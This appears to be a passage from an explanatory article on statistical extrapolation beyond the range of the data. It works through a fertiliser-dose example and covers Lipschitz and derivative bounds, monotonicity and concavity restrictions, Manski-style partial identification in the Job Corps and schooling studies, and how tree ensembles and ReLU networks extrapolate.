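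E(y) − b·E|z − t| and E(y) + b·E|z − t|,

where z is the treatment a person actually chose. These bounds are sharp if the outcome itself has no upper or lower limit, and they are narrowest when t is the median of the chosen treatments.

If farmers had picked the doses in the fertiliser example, the bounds would be wider than under random assignment. We assume that the doses are spread evenly over the same ranges, with the same average gain at each dose. The overall average gain is 29.8. With b = 10, the bounds at dose 12 become [−46.6, 106.3] instead of [19.5, 79.5]. At dose 2, which many farmers used, they are [0.5, 59.1], whereas the randomised trial identifies m(2) as exactly 18.

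Kim and colleagues prove that, under the limit alone, the sharp bounds on the effect of moving from t′ up to t are −b(t − t′) and b(t − t′), whatever the data are. To narrow these bounds, they add two assumptions from earlier work by Manski and John Pepper. One is that more treatment never lowers a group's average outcome. The other is that people who chose more treatment would, on average, do at least as well as others under any given treatment.

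Kim and colleagues' main application is Job Corps, an American training programme for people aged 16 to 24. The original study randomly assigned applicants to the programme or a control group, but participants decided how long to train. Kim and colleagues used data on 8,306 people and considered up to 40 weeks of training. For weekly earnings four years later, they set b at $1.14 per week of training. This combines 80 cents from a deliberately high estimate of the programme's effect on wages with 33 cents from its effect on employment, which they had increased by half for safety. They then rounded up the total.

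These are the resulting bounds on how much 16 weeks of training would raise average weekly earnings above those of the control group.

| Assumptions | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| More training never hurts | −$97.36 | $852.17 |
| More training never hurts, and b = $1.14 | $11.49 | $22.06 |
| More training never hurts, and longer trainees do at least as well | $13.31 | $23.67 |
| All three | $13.31 | $22.06 |

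The limit on steepness, b, greatly narrows the first interval. The assumption about who chooses longer training narrows it about as much on its own, and adding b to that assumption lowers the upper end by only $1.61.

Kim and colleagues also varied b when bounding the benefit of going from 16 to 36 weeks. Without b, the other two assumptions allow at most $22.72. With b = $0.50, the maximum is $10.00, which is 20 weeks times 50 cents, so the earnings data don't affect it. With b = $1 it is $18.05, and with b = $2 it is $22.58, so b hardly matters. The data and the limit both affect the maximum only when b is between about $0.70 and $2.20.

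The results are less encouraging in the schooling application, which uses the log hourly wages of 1,257 white men who worked full time throughout 1994. Setting b = 0.2, or roughly a 20% wage increase per year of schooling, doesn't improve the upper bound on the effect of going from 12 to 16 years. The limit starts to help only at about 0.14, which is harder to defend. Most published estimates of the return to a year of schooling are below 0.1, but they are averages, whereas b must cover the steepest year for every group, including perhaps the year in which students get their degree.

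Sometimes the limit follows from the subject matter. Kim and colleagues give the example of a factory that processes a raw material. An extra kilogram of input cannot add more than a kilogram of output, so b = 1. In other cases, they say, choosing b involves a "subjective belief" about how large effects can be, and the bounds are conditional on that belief.

The limit need not be proportional to distance either. Kim and colleagues allow any known function ω, called a modulus of continuity, such that outcomes at two treatments a distance d apart differ by at most ω(d). Knowing ω gives a single δ that works for every allowed function, which ordinary continuity does not provide. In the randomised fertiliser trial, ω(d) = 18√d is compatible with the data and allows a change of about 31 between doses 9 and 12, close to the 30 allowed by L = 10. Between doses 9 and 21 it allows a change of about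 62, whereas L = 10 allows 120.

### Taking the limit from the data

Pfister and Bühlmann assume that the q-th derivative of m, for some chosen order q, stays within the range of values it takes on the support, so the researcher doesn't have to supply a numerical limit. With several predictors, they require this separately in every direction.

The bounds then follow from Taylor's theorem. For an observed dose s and any other dose x,

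m(x) = m(s) + m′(s)(x − s) + … + m⁽q⁾(ξ)(x − s)^q/q!

where the dots stand for the terms of order 2 to q − 1, and ξ is some dose between s and x. The trial identifies every term except the last, because ξ may be off the support. The assumption limits that last term. Putting in the smallest and largest values it could have gives an interval for m(x), and the researcher again keeps the values that satisfy the intervals from all observed doses. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that every function that matches m on the support and meets the assumption stays within these bounds.

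With q = 1, the assumption concerns the slope, which falls from 10 at dose 0 to 1 at dose 9. Starting from dose 4, m(5) is between 33 and 42. Starting from dose 6, it is between 32 and 41. The bounds are therefore [33, 41], slightly narrower than with L = 10, which also allowed the curve to fall. At dose 12, the bounds are 49.5 + 3 × 1 = 52.5 and 49.5 + 3 × 10 = 79.5.

With q = 2, the assumption concerns the second derivative, which is −1 at every dose in the trial, so the upper and lower bounds are equal. Both are 32 + 6 − 0.5 = 37.5 at dose 5 and 49.5 + 3 − 4.5 = 48 at dose 12.

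| Assumption | Dose 5 | Dose 12 |
|---|---|---|
| L = 10 | 32 to 42 | 19.5 to 79.5 |
| L = 20 | 22 to 52 | −10.5 to 109.5 |
| Slope stays in its observed range (q = 1) | 33 to 41 | 52.5 to 79.5 |
| Second derivative stays in its observed range (q = 2) | 37.5 | 48 |
| True value | 37.5 | 48 |

The two orders give contradictory predictions at dose 12. If the slope can't fall below 1, a dose of 12 must do better than a dose of 9, but if the second derivative stays at −1, it must do worse. No function can satisfy both assumptions above dose 9, although the trial data fit each one perfectly. Choosing q therefore means making a substantive claim about fertiliser, not just adjusting a technical setting.

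The order q = 2 gets the right answer here only because I made the true curve a parabola.

If the gain instead stayed at its peak of 50 from dose 10 onwards, m(12) would be 50. Both L = 10 and L = 20 allow this value, but neither order does.

The failure of q = 1 at dose 12 doesn't depend on where the trial happened to stop. When returns diminish steadily, the slope is lowest at the last dose tried and keeps falling after it, so the true curve immediately drops below the lower bound. If the trial had stopped at dose 4, for example, the observed slopes would have run from 6 to 10, and the bounds at dose 5 would have been [38, 42], just missing the true value of 37.5. The same thing happens at any order if the relevant derivative is at its highest or lowest observed value at the edge of the data and keeps moving in the same direction beyond it.

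For a single prediction, Pfister and Bühlmann recommend the midpoint of the bounds, which minimises the worst possible squared error. With q = 1, the midpoint at dose 12 is 66, and its error would be at most 13.5 if the assumption were true. The assumption is false, and the error is 18. With L = 10, the midpoint is 49.5, which equals the gain at the nearest observed dose.

They also propose measuring how serious an extrapolation is by dividing the width of the bounds by the standard deviation of individual outcomes around their average. A score above 1 is a reason for caution. If individual gains have a standard deviation of 10, dose 12 scores 2.7 with q = 1 but zero with q = 2, which would normally mean there is no extrapolation to worry about. Because the score is calculated as if the assumption were true, it can't show that the assumption is wrong.

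In practice the researchers must also estimate the derivatives. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that the estimated bounds converge to the true ones if the estimates of m and its derivatives up to order q converge everywhere on the support. But derivatives are harder to estimate than averages, and errors in them change the prediction more the farther it is from the data. Three units away, an error of 0.5 changes the prediction by 1.5 if it is in the slope and by 2.25 if it is in the second derivative.

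### Why the number matters where there are data

A finite trial leaves gaps between doses, even on the support. With 7,000 fields spread over 7 units of dose, neighbouring doses are about 0.001 apart, and continuity alone doesn't limit how much m can change between them. With L = 10, m can change by only about 0.01. Consistency didn't require a value for L because these gaps close as the trial grows, but we do need one to say how accurate an estimate is after 7,000 fields.

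Researchers usually express accuracy with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated to contain the true value in 95% of samples. Armstrong and Kolesár (2015), in *Optimal inference in a class of regression models*, examine a common method for calculating it. The researcher averages over a window slightly narrower than the most accurate one, ignores the bias, and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard deviations of the average. For any fixed differentiable function, the share of samples in which the interval contains the true value approaches 95% as the sample size grows. But at any given sample size, that share can be arbitrarily close to zero if the function is steep enough.

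At dose 4, the edge of the gap, a window that reaches down to 3.9 contains about 100 fields. If individual gains have a standard deviation of 10, their average has a standard deviation of 1. If m rises at a rate C through the window, the average is too low by 0.05C as an estimate of m(4). With the true slope of about 6, the interval contains m(4) in 94% of samples. With a slope of 40 this falls to 48%, and with a slope of 100 to about 0.1%. Armstrong and Kolesár point out that any choice of bandwidth therefore implies a limit on steepness, whether or not the researcher states it. Here, the interval contains m(4) in more than 90% of samples only if the slope is below about 13.

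The researchers would notice a slope of 100 if it extended over a whole unit of dose, but not if it belonged to a narrow spike, like the bump in Stone's proof. A spike at dose 2 that is 5 units tall, with sides of slope 1,000, is 0.01 wide and covers about ten fields. It would raise their average gain by about 2.5 units, but the scatter in an average of ten fields is about 3.2. An interval that must be right with or without the spike therefore has to be wide.

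Stating L removes the problem. Armstrong and Kolesár calculate the largest bias that L permits and widen the interval to allow for it. In a simple version for dose 2 with L = 10, using a window of 0.12 on either side gives a bias of at most 0.6. Adding 1.96 standard deviations gives an interval of about ±1.9. With L = 20, the best window is narrower and the interval is about ±2.3. With eight times as many fields, both intervals would be half as wide. But at dose 12, doubling L doubles the width of the bounds, and adding fields does not reduce it.

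Letting the data choose L, so that the interval is short when the curve is flat, fails in the related problem of estimating a probability density. Low (1997), in *On nonparametric confidence intervals*, showed that if the only restriction is a limit on a derivative, an interval that adapts to the data can't shrink at a faster rate than one of fixed length and still be reliable for every permitted density. Cai and Low (2004), in *An Adaptation Theory for Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*, derived precise lower limits on the expected length of adaptive intervals.

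Armstrong and Kolesár extend the result to regression and calculate how much shorter the intervals could be. Under a Lipschitz limit and in large samples, an interval designed to be as short as possible when the curve is flat is only about 4% shorter than the fixed-length one. A method that gives much shorter intervals than this must be unreliable for some function that the limit permits. In their simulations of regression discontinuity designs, intervals with popular data-driven bandwidths contained the true value less often than they should have.

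Low found that restrictions on a function's shape can be an exception, and the spike shows why. Suppose the researchers know that the average gain never falls as the dose rises from 0 to 4. If m(2) were 23 instead of 18, the gain would have to be at least 23 at every higher dose. The original curve doesn't reach 23 until a dose of about 2.65, so the average gain of the roughly 650 fields in between would be about 2.5 units higher. The researchers would easily notice, because the scatter in that average is only 0.4.

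## Predictions from linearity, monotonicity and convexity

The assumption that the average gain never falls as the dose rises is a *shape restriction*. It concerns the form of the curve and, unlike a Lipschitz limit, doesn't require choosing a number. Shape restrictions can be extended to untried doses. Linearity is the strongest of the common ones and the usual choice in practice.

### Straight lines and other formulas

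If m is linear, so that m(x) = a + bx, the average gains at any two doses in the trial determine a and b, and therefore the average gain at every other dose. Manski notes that this approach also works with several predictors, as long as no predictor is a linear combination of the others.

In the fertiliser trial, the average gain is not linear in dose, so different pairs of doses give different lines. The line through the gains at doses 0 and 9 predicts 66 at dose 12, and the line through the gains at doses 4 and 6 predicts 72. Someone who doesn't check for linearity can still fit a line by least squares. With doses spread evenly over the support, the fitted line is 6.1 + 5.44x. It predicts 33.3 at dose 5 and 71.4 at dose 12, where the true averages are 37.5 and 48.

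The line already misfits the doses in the trial, giving 27.9 at dose 4 instead of 32 and 55.1 at dose 9 instead of 49.5. The standard error doesn't reflect this misfit. With 7,000 fields and a standard deviation of 10, the usual 95% interval for the height of the line at dose 12 is 71.4 ± 0.7. The interval is short because the data locate the best-fitting line very precisely, but that precision is of little use when m isn't a line. The best-fitting line also depends on which doses the researchers tried. A line fitted only to fields with doses from 6 to 9 would predict 57.8 at dose 12, and one fitted only to fields with doses from 0 to 4 would predict 97.3.

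A quadratic, a + bx + cx², has three unknown coefficients, so three doses determine it. It recovers the true formula and predicts 37.5 and 48. The extra coefficient makes the estimate less precise. With the same 7,000 fields, the interval at dose 12 is about ±2.0, nearly three times as wide as the line's, but it is centred on the true value.

The quadratic works because the true curve remains a parabola after dose 9. But a curve that stays at its peak of 50 from dose 10 onwards fits the trial just as well. Manski distinguishes a formula's failure on the support, for which statisticians have well-developed tests, from failure off the support, which is "inherently not detectable". Researchers who disagree about which of these two curves is right can settle the matter only by trying a dose above 10.

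In Aboutaleb and colleagues' example of a taxed product, a quadratic fits the recorded prices and quantities best. An economist instead starts from the theory that demand falls as price rises, fits a straight line, and finds the expected negative slope. Aboutaleb and colleagues favour the line for predicting demand at prices outside the data because it has a theory behind it. But the theory gives only the direction of the effect, so any falling curve would agree with it. The specific prediction at a new price comes from the further assumption that demand is linear in price.

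### Direction without a formula

A function m is increasing, in the weak sense used here, if m(s) ≤ m(x) whenever s ≤ x. It may be flat in places but never falls. A function is decreasing if m(s) ≥ m(x) whenever s ≤ x, and monotone if it is either increasing or decreasing.

If m is increasing, its value at an untried dose is at least as high as at every lower dose in the trial and at most as high as at every higher one. The best floor for m(5) is therefore m(4) = 32, and the best ceiling is m(6) = 42. Every value from 32 to 42 is possible, since a curve can go up steeply just after dose 4 or wait until just before dose 6. (L = 10 gave the same bounds at dose 5, but only by coincidence.)

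At dose 12, the floor is m(9) = 49.5. There is no ceiling, because the trial has no higher dose.

The true value at dose 12 is 48, below the floor set by monotonicity. The researchers could not have detected this problem from the trial, because the average gain rises all the way to dose 9 and turns down only after dose 10. So weakening linearity to monotonicity avoids the far too high prediction of 71.4 but doesn't guarantee bounds that contain the true value.

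Monotonicity depends only on the order of the doses, so measuring them on a logarithmic scale or ranking them would leave the bounds unchanged. This is convenient when the predictor has no natural unit, as with school grades or degrees of agreement in a survey.

### Diminishing returns

Many agronomists would be more confident that each extra unit of fertiliser adds less than the one before. This is concavity. A function is *concave* if the chord between any two points on its graph never goes above the graph. For doses a < x < b,

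m(x) ≥ [(b − x)·m(a) + (x − a)·m(b)]/(b − a).

A *convex* function is a concave one turned upside down, so the inequality reverses and every floor below becomes a ceiling.

At dose 5, the chord from dose 4 to dose 6 gives a floor of (32 + 42)/2 = 37. For the ceiling, suppose that a and b are both in the trial and x lies beyond them, so a < b < x. Now b is the dose in the middle, and m(b) must be on or above the chord from a to x. Rearranging that inequality gives

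m(x) ≤ m(b) + (x − b)·(m(b) − m(a))/(b − a).

The right-hand side is the height at x of the extended line through a and b. Extending the line through doses 3 and 4 gives an upper bound of 38.5 at dose 5. If we move the lower dose closer to 4, the line approaches the tangent at dose 4, which has slope 6, and the upper bound drops to 38. The tangent at dose 6, extended backwards, also gives 38. The bounds are therefore [37, 38], a tenth as wide as under monotonicity, and they contain the true value, 37.5.

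The same formula gives an upper bound at dose 12 of 66 using doses 0 and 9, 54 using doses 8 and 9, and 52.5 using the tangent at dose 9. Concavity gives no lower bound there, because a concave curve can fall arbitrarily steeply after the last observed dose.

If researchers assume that m is both increasing and concave, they can combine the lower bound from one assumption with the upper bound from the other.

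| Assumption | Dose 5 | Dose 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (least squares) | 33.3 | 71.4 |
| Quadratic | 37.5 | 48 |
| Increasing | 32 to 42 | at least 49.5 |
| Concave | 37 to 38 | at most 52.5 |
| Increasing and concave | 37 to 38 | 49.5 to 52.5 |
| True value | 37.5 | 48 |

The combined interval at dose 12 is 3 units wide and does not contain the true value. The true curve is concave, but concavity gives only the upper bound. The lower bound comes from monotonicity, which fails after dose 10. The trial data are consistent with both assumptions together.

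One could instead get a lower bound by limiting how sharply the curve may bend. *Simultaneity with Downward Sloping Demand*, an unpublished paper by Manski (1994), points out that monotonicity and linearity are both restrictions on derivatives, with monotonicity restricting the first and linearity fixing the second at zero. *Partial Identification of Expectations with Interval Data* (2018) varies the restriction on the second derivative continuously. It bounds the mortality of American women aged 50 to 54 by their rank in the distribution of education under monotonicity, several limits on curvature, both together, and linearity, where the curvature limit is zero.

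In the trial, suppose the second derivative always lies between −C and 0. The curve has slope 1 at dose 9, so m(12) lies between 52.5 − 4.5C and 52.5. The bounds are [48, 52.5] with C = 1 and [43.5, 52.5] with C = 2, and both intervals contain the true value. The trial rules out any C below 1 but none from 1 upward, so the researchers still have to justify their choice of C, as they did with L.

### Inside a gap and beyond the last dose

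Shape restrictions constrained m more tightly at dose 5 than at dose 12, partly because dose 5 has observed doses on both sides and dose 12 has them on only one. Monotonicity needs observed doses on both sides to bound m from above and below. Concavity needs them for its lower bound, which is the chord joining the observed points on either side.

More doses below 9 would not help with this. The best floor from monotonicity is m(9), however much the researchers know about lower doses, and the best ceiling from concavity depends only on the curve's height and slope at dose 9. One well-measured dose above 12 would help a great deal. If the researchers also tried dose 15, they would find an average gain of 37.5, which is less than m(9), so they would learn that m isn't increasing. The chord from dose 9 to dose 15 has height 43.5 at dose 12, so concavity alone would put m(12) in [43.5, 52.5].

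Even with these restrictions, a wide gap between observed doses can leave predictions imprecise. If the trial had skipped all doses between 3 and 7, the bounds at dose 5 would be [25.5, 45.5] under monotonicity and [35.5, 39.5] under concavity. Doubling the gap doubles the width of the first interval and quadruples that of the second, although the second remains much narrower.

A known range for the outcome can partly replace the missing observation. Suppose, as before, that no field can gain more than 200 units or lose more than 50. Then the bounds at dose 12 become [49.5, 200] under monotonicity and [−50, 52.5] under concavity. Both intervals are now finite, but the endpoints 200 and −50 come from the assumed range rather than from the trial.

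Concavity can make better use of the outcome's range. If m is concave up to dose 20, and the average at dose 20 is at least −50, then m(12) can't be below the chord that runs from 49.5 at dose 9 to −50 at dose 20. The chord's height at dose 12 is 22.4, so the bounds are [22.4, 52.5]. In effect, the worst possible outcome at dose 20 serves as an observation, so dose 12 is again in a gap between two points. This requires diminishing returns to hold up to dose 20, though nobody has tried a dose above 9.

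### When every field has its own curve

So far the researchers have assigned the doses. If farmers choose their own, those who choose high doses may have better soil, so the groups are no longer comparable. For this setting, Manski (1997), in *Monotone Treatment Response*, imposes shape restrictions on every individual separately. Each field j has its own response curve y_j(t), the gain it would have at dose t. The data contain one point on each curve, at the dose the farmer chose.

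Manski finds the curves of the assumed shape that pass through each individual's point, then averages over the population. He assumes nothing about how people choose their treatment or whether one person's curve resembles another's.

Suppose every curve is increasing. A field that got dose z and gained y would gain at least y at any higher dose and at most y at any lower one. Let y₀ and y₁ be the lowest and highest possible outcomes. Then the population's average outcome at dose t is at least

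E(y | z ≤ t)·P(z ≤ t) + y₀·P(z > t)

and at most

E(y | z ≥ t)·P(z ≥ t) + y₁·P(z < t).

As Molinari (2020) explains in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, these bounds use everyone's outcomes, including those of people who did not get treatment t. They can therefore be informative even when nobody got it. Without monotonicity, the same data would imply only that the average outcome under such a treatment lies between y₀ and y₁.

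Suppose the doses in the fertiliser example are self-chosen, the averages at each dose are the same, and gains lie between 0 and 200. The lower limit follows from monotonicity, because a field's gain at dose 0 is zero by definition. The bounds are then [9.9, 134.2] at dose 5 and [29.8, 200] at dose 12. Under random assignment, monotonicity gave narrower bounds of [32, 42] at dose 5 and a lower bound of 49.5 at dose 12. Most of that precision came from being able to compare different fields.

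Manski's 1994 paper had already applied the method to crime in 22 Wisconsin cities. It assumes that adding police officers would never increase crime in any of the cities. It does not restrict how cities choose the size of their police force, which is useful because a city with a lot of crime may hire more officers for that reason.

The lowest police density in any city was 13.4 officers per 10,000 residents, so a density of 12 was below the range of the data. Under the monotonicity assumption, every city would have had at least as much crime at a density of 12 as it did at its actual density. The average would therefore have been at least the recorded 536.6 serious crimes per 10,000 residents. The assumption gives no upper bound on the average.

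At a density of 24, the average crime rate still has no upper bound. Twenty of the 22 cities had fewer officers than that, so with 24 their crime rates would have been no higher than recorded. But Racine and Milwaukee had more than 24, and with fewer officers their crime rates could have been higher than recorded by any amount. The median does have an upper bound, which Manski puts at 540.7, because two cities can't raise it without limit. These figures ignore sampling error, which is considerable with 22 cities.

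Adding concavity is less useful here than in the randomised trial, because a chord needs two points and each individual supplies only one. Manski gets a second point by assuming that the treatment can be zero and the outcome can't be negative. If a field gained y at dose z, a concave curve must then be at or above the line from the origin through that point at lower doses, and at or below it at higher doses. So the gain at dose t is at least y·t/z if t is less than z, and at most y·t/z if t is greater.

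With self-chosen doses, assuming that each field's curve is increasing and concave gives bounds of [23.3, 45.6] at dose 5 and [29.8, 93.9] at dose 12. The upper bound at dose 12 is now finite, even without assuming an upper limit on the outcome. But Okumura and Usui (2014), in *Concave-monotone treatment response and monotone treatment selection*, note that if either the treatment or the outcome has no known lower limit, adding concavity doesn't tighten the bounds that monotonicity gives.

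### Comparing people who chose differently

Another way to narrow the bounds is to restrict how the groups differ. Economists often use an *instrumental variable*, a characteristic such as distance from a college, and assume that people with different values of it would have the same average wage if they had the same schooling. Such claims of equality are hard to defend. Manski and Pepper (2000), in *Monotone Instrumental Variables*, replace the equality with an inequality. A variable v is a *monotone instrument* if

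E(y(t) | v = u₂) ≥ E(y(t) | v = u₁) whenever u₂ ≥ u₁, for every treatment t.

For example, if test scores are a monotone instrument, people with higher scores would earn at least as much on average as people with lower scores, given the same schooling. This assumption is easy to confuse with monotone response. Manski and Pepper (2008), in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, warn that "response is monotone in v" can mean either. The monotone instrument assumption is about differences between people under the same treatment, while monotone response is about how the same person's outcome changes across treatments.

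To use a monotone instrument, the researcher first calculates a floor and a ceiling for the average outcome in each group without it. The researcher can then raise a group's floor to the highest floor of any group with a lower v, and lower its ceiling to the lowest ceiling of any group with a higher v. If the original floors and ceilings already rise with v, the instrument does not narrow the bounds. The working-paper version of the article, *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling* (Manski and Pepper, 1998), uses scores on an American military aptitude test and finds that they have little power on their own. The bounds on the return to schooling become fairly tight only under two further assumptions.

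Kim and colleagues borrowed two assumptions for Job Corps, monotone response and *monotone treatment selection*. The second uses the chosen treatment as the instrument. It assumes that if everyone had the same schooling, people who chose more would on average do at least as well as people who chose less.

Okumura and Usui use wage data from 2000 on 1,280 white American men who worked full time, taken from the same survey that Manski and Pepper had used for 1994. The average log hourly wage was 2.727 among men with 12 years of schooling and 3.251 among men with 16. If the first group had also had 16 years, their average would have been at least 2.727 under monotone response and at most 3.251 under monotone selection. The four extra years would therefore have raised their average by at most 0.524, or 0.131 per year. Neither bound requires a limit on how high wages can be.

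Concavity lowers the ceiling further, from 3.251 to 3.149. Men who left school before 12 years averaged 2.516, and by monotone selection the men with 12 years would have averaged at least that if they had left early too, which gives a second point on their curve. Okumura and Usui treat their five schooling groups as evenly spaced, so the line through the two points rises by 2.727 − 2.516 = 0.211 per step and reaches 3.149 two steps later, at 16 years.

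The table gives Okumura and Usui's upper bounds on the average return to a year of college, for all the men together. The lower bound is zero in every case.

| Assumptions | Highest return per year, in log wages |
|---|---|
| Monotone and concave response (Manski) | 0.608 |
| Monotone response and monotone selection (Manski and Pepper) | 0.138 |
| All three | 0.115 |

A return of 0.608 means that wages rise by 84% with each year of college, which is implausible even without data. The figure is so high partly because of how the groups are spaced. Concavity, unlike monotonicity, depends on how one measures the predictor, and numbering the groups from 1 to 5 makes 16 years of schooling twice as much as 12. If we count years instead, taking 10 for the men who left school early and 14 for those with some college, the same averages give about 0.22, which is still too high to be of much use.

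The bound of 0.138 is far more informative, mostly because it assumes monotone selection. It is barely above 0.131, the return that Okumura and Usui estimate by fitting a straight line without correcting for ability. The bound of 0.115 is slightly lower than 0.131, but it is biased downwards because, in a finite sample, the lowest of several estimated upper bounds tends to be too low by chance. Three methods of correcting for this bias give bounds between 0.119 and 0.129, with confidence limits reaching 0.143.

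It's also doubtful that log wages are concave in schooling. Okumura and Usui acknowledge that concavity may fail if employers pay extra for a diploma or a degree. *Unobserved Ability and the Return to Schooling* estimates a flexible curve from the same survey and finds it strongly convex. The return is at most 1% a year until grade 11 and 3.7% in grade 12, and it exceeds 10% only from grade 14 to grade 16. This estimate relies on the assumptions of a detailed model of how young people decide when to leave school, but it suggests the opposite of the concavity that the 0.115 requires.

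Monotone selection can also fail if people choose the career in which their own skills pay best. A future lawyer who had left school at 16 might then have earned less than the people who actually left at that age. Where the assumption is credible, it can still improve on a regression. Mariotti and Meinecke extended it to African men in South Africa, many of whom had no recorded wage because they weren't working. Their upper bounds on the return to schooling were 12.64% in 1995 and 10.68% in 2000, while ordinary regressions gave more than 15% in both years.

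With monotone selection, Manski and Pepper's bounds work without a limit on the outcome even at a treatment that nobody chose, but only up to the highest treatment that somebody received. In the fertiliser example, monotone selection would mean that fields whose farmers chose higher doses would do at least as well as the others at any given dose. At dose 5, fields with lower doses would then average at most 42, the gain of the fields that got dose 6, and fields with higher doses would average at least 32. This gives bounds of [23.6, 43.9] without assuming a limit of 200 on the gain. At dose 12, the lower bound is 29.8, but there is no upper bound without such a limit, because no farmer chose a dose of 12 or more.

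### Two predictors that move together

When one predictor is an exact function of another, changing the first while holding the second fixed always means leaving the support. Suppose a farmer wants to know what more phosphate in a fertiliser would do with nitrogen held fixed. Let v be the amount of nitrogen and w the amount of phosphate, with w = f(v) in all the data for some function f.

Linearity may or may not help. Let m(w, v) = a + bw + cv, where b is the effect of a unit of phosphate. If the product always contains half as much phosphate as nitrogen, then w = v/2 and

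m = a + (b/2 + c)·v.

The data determine only the sum b/2 + c. An average gain of 10 per unit of nitrogen is consistent with both b = 20, c = 0 and b = 0, c = 10. Manski shows that linearity identifies the comparison if f is not linear.

For example, let w = v²/4, so that nitrogen doses of 0, 2 and 4 come with 0, 1 and 4 units of phosphate. Suppose the average gains are 0, 20 and 44. Then a = 0, b + 2c = 20 and 4b + 4c = 44, which gives b = 2 and c = 9. With nitrogen fixed at 4, raising phosphate from 1 to 4 increases the average gain by 6.

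The answer depends entirely on the slight bend in the gains, which rise by 20 and then by 24. Linearity rules out a curved effect of nitrogen, so under that assumption the bend must come from phosphate. But if phosphate did nothing and nitrogen alone produced a gain of 9v + v²/2, the data would be identical and the true effect would be zero.

If we assume only that the average gain increases in both nutrients, then m(1, 4) must lie between m(1, 2) = 20 and m(4, 4) = 44. The effect of the extra phosphate is therefore between 0 and 24. This range is much less precise than 6, but it allows for the extra phosphate having no effect.

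### Additivity and periodicity

Additivity, m(w, v) = p(w) + q(v), allows curved effects. But it can't separate the effects of nitrogen and phosphate when each amount of one is always paired with one particular amount of the other, because any part of q(v) could be moved into p(w) without changing the fit to the data. Additivity is more useful when the data contain some combinations of the two but not others.

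Suppose wet fields have an average total yield of 118 units at dose 2 and 132 at dose 4, while dry fields average 90 at dose 4 and have never received dose 2. Under additivity, going from dose 4 to dose 2 lowers the average yield by the same 14 units in dry fields as in wet ones, so the prediction for dry fields at dose 2 is 90 − 14 = 76.

This prediction requires a dose that was tried on both wet and dry fields. If wet fields had received only doses up to 4 and dry fields only doses from 6 up, additivity would not have identified the average yield for dry fields at dose 2. It also doesn't identify yields at dose 12, which nobody has tried on any field. The prediction also depends on the scale. If fertiliser changes yields by the same *percentage* on wet and dry fields, so that the logarithm of the yield is additive, the prediction is 90 × 118/132 = 80.5. With only three of the four combinations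 in the data, additivity in the yield and additivity in its logarithm both fit perfectly.

Periodicity is the assumption that the function repeats, m(x + P) = m(x), for some period P. It makes no sense for fertiliser, but it does for seasonal quantities such as the average temperature in a town as a function of the date. Any future date is off the support, beyond the last observation, where monotonicity and concavity would give at most a bound on one side. If the period is one year, the average for 15 July 2030 equals the average for 15 July 2025, so one complete year of records identifies the average at every future date.

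But one year of records can't show whether the pattern repeats. With forty years, the researchers might find that recent Julys are warmer than earlier ones, which would refute strict periodicity. They could then assume a seasonal cycle plus a trend. They could still extend the cycle to 2030, but extending the trend would require a separate restriction, such as linearity. Even forty years of readings would leave the temperature at 2 a.m. unknown if they were all taken between 6 a.m. and 8 p.m.

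## Tests on simulated data and on withheld ranges of real data

The monotonicity assumption implied an average gain of at least 49.5 at dose 12, but the true value was 48. We could see that mistake only because we know the formula behind the example, which the researchers in the trial don't. Statisticians test prediction methods in the same way when they run simulations. They choose a regression function, generate data from it over part of the range, and compare a method's predictions with the true values elsewhere. With real data nobody knows the true function, but a researcher can withhold part of the observed range, predict the outcomes there from the rest, and compare the predictions with the observed outcomes.

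### Trees outside their data

Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, generated data from a cubic curve with the predictor between −2 and 2, fitted three common kinds of model, and plotted the predictions over a wider range. The linear model missed the curve's bends. The predictions from a forest of decision trees became constant as soon as they left the range of the data. A neural network with 100 hidden units fitted the data almost perfectly, but its predictions beyond the data took an arbitrary direction.

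A regression tree predicts a constant beyond the data because it divides the range of the predictor into intervals and predicts the average outcome in each. If the last split in the fertiliser trial is at dose 8.9, the tree predicts about 49.4 for every higher dose, whether 9, 12 or 1,000. Random forests and boosted trees combine many such trees, so their predictions also become constant. In the gap between doses 4 and 6, a tree usually puts its split halfway, and the prediction jumps from about 32 to about 42 at dose 5.

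Flat extrapolation isn't always a defect. Shen and Meinshausen point out that a tree ensemble never predicts a value outside the range of observed outcomes, which may be what the user wants. Some researchers choose flat extrapolation on purpose. Buriticá and Engelke (2024) report in *Progression* that models of insurance losses and fire risk often hold the prediction constant above the largest observation, or leave out cases beyond it.

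Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, measured the error that the flat prediction causes. They generated outcomes from the linear function 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃, plus a little noise, with all three predictors between 0 and 1. They then tested two kinds of tree on new data from the same range, from a partly overlapping range (0.8 to 1.5), and from a range wholly outside it (1.3 to 2.0). One kind predicted a constant in each of its cells. The other could switch to a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown function as a random curve whose values at nearby points are correlated.

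The two trees did about equally well inside the data, and the gap between them widened with distance from the data. This was unavoidable because the average outcome never exceeds 6 in the training range but lies between 7.8 and 12 in the far range. The predictions of a tree with constant cells are therefore at least about 1.8 too low at every far test point, and about 4 too low on average.

But the true function was linear, which favours any method that continues a trend. Far enough from the data, a Gaussian process with the usual choice of correlations returns to a baseline called the prior mean, so its prediction eventually goes flat again if that baseline is constant. Andonovikj and colleagues say that the direction and size of the extrapolation depend on these choices, and they advise caution. They also report lower errors on 14 of 20 standard data sets, but those tests used random splits,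 and the researchers picked the type of correlation that did best on the test data, which biases the comparison in favour of the new method.

### Why ReLU networks become straight lines

The most common building block of a simple neural network is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, wx + b) with weights w and b. With one predictor, a unit is zero on one side of a kink and a straight line on the other. A network with one layer adds these units up, so its prediction consists of straight segments joined at kinks. Adding layers produces more kinks, but the segments remain straight. The prediction is a single straight line everywhere beyond the last kink.

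That alone isn't very informative, since the last kink could be far beyond the data, with any number of turns before it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that training puts the last kink close to the data. Their theorem covers two-layer networks trained by gradient descent on squared error. As the predictors tv move away from the origin in any direction v, the slope of the prediction approaches a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. The slope is within ε of that constant once t is of order 1/ε.

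The proof covers an idealised network that is infinitely wide and learns in infinitely small steps, because training is then equivalent to kernel regression, a simpler method that mathematicians can analyse. So Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths, with different learning rates and batch sizes, and fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions outside the data. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation in those predictions.

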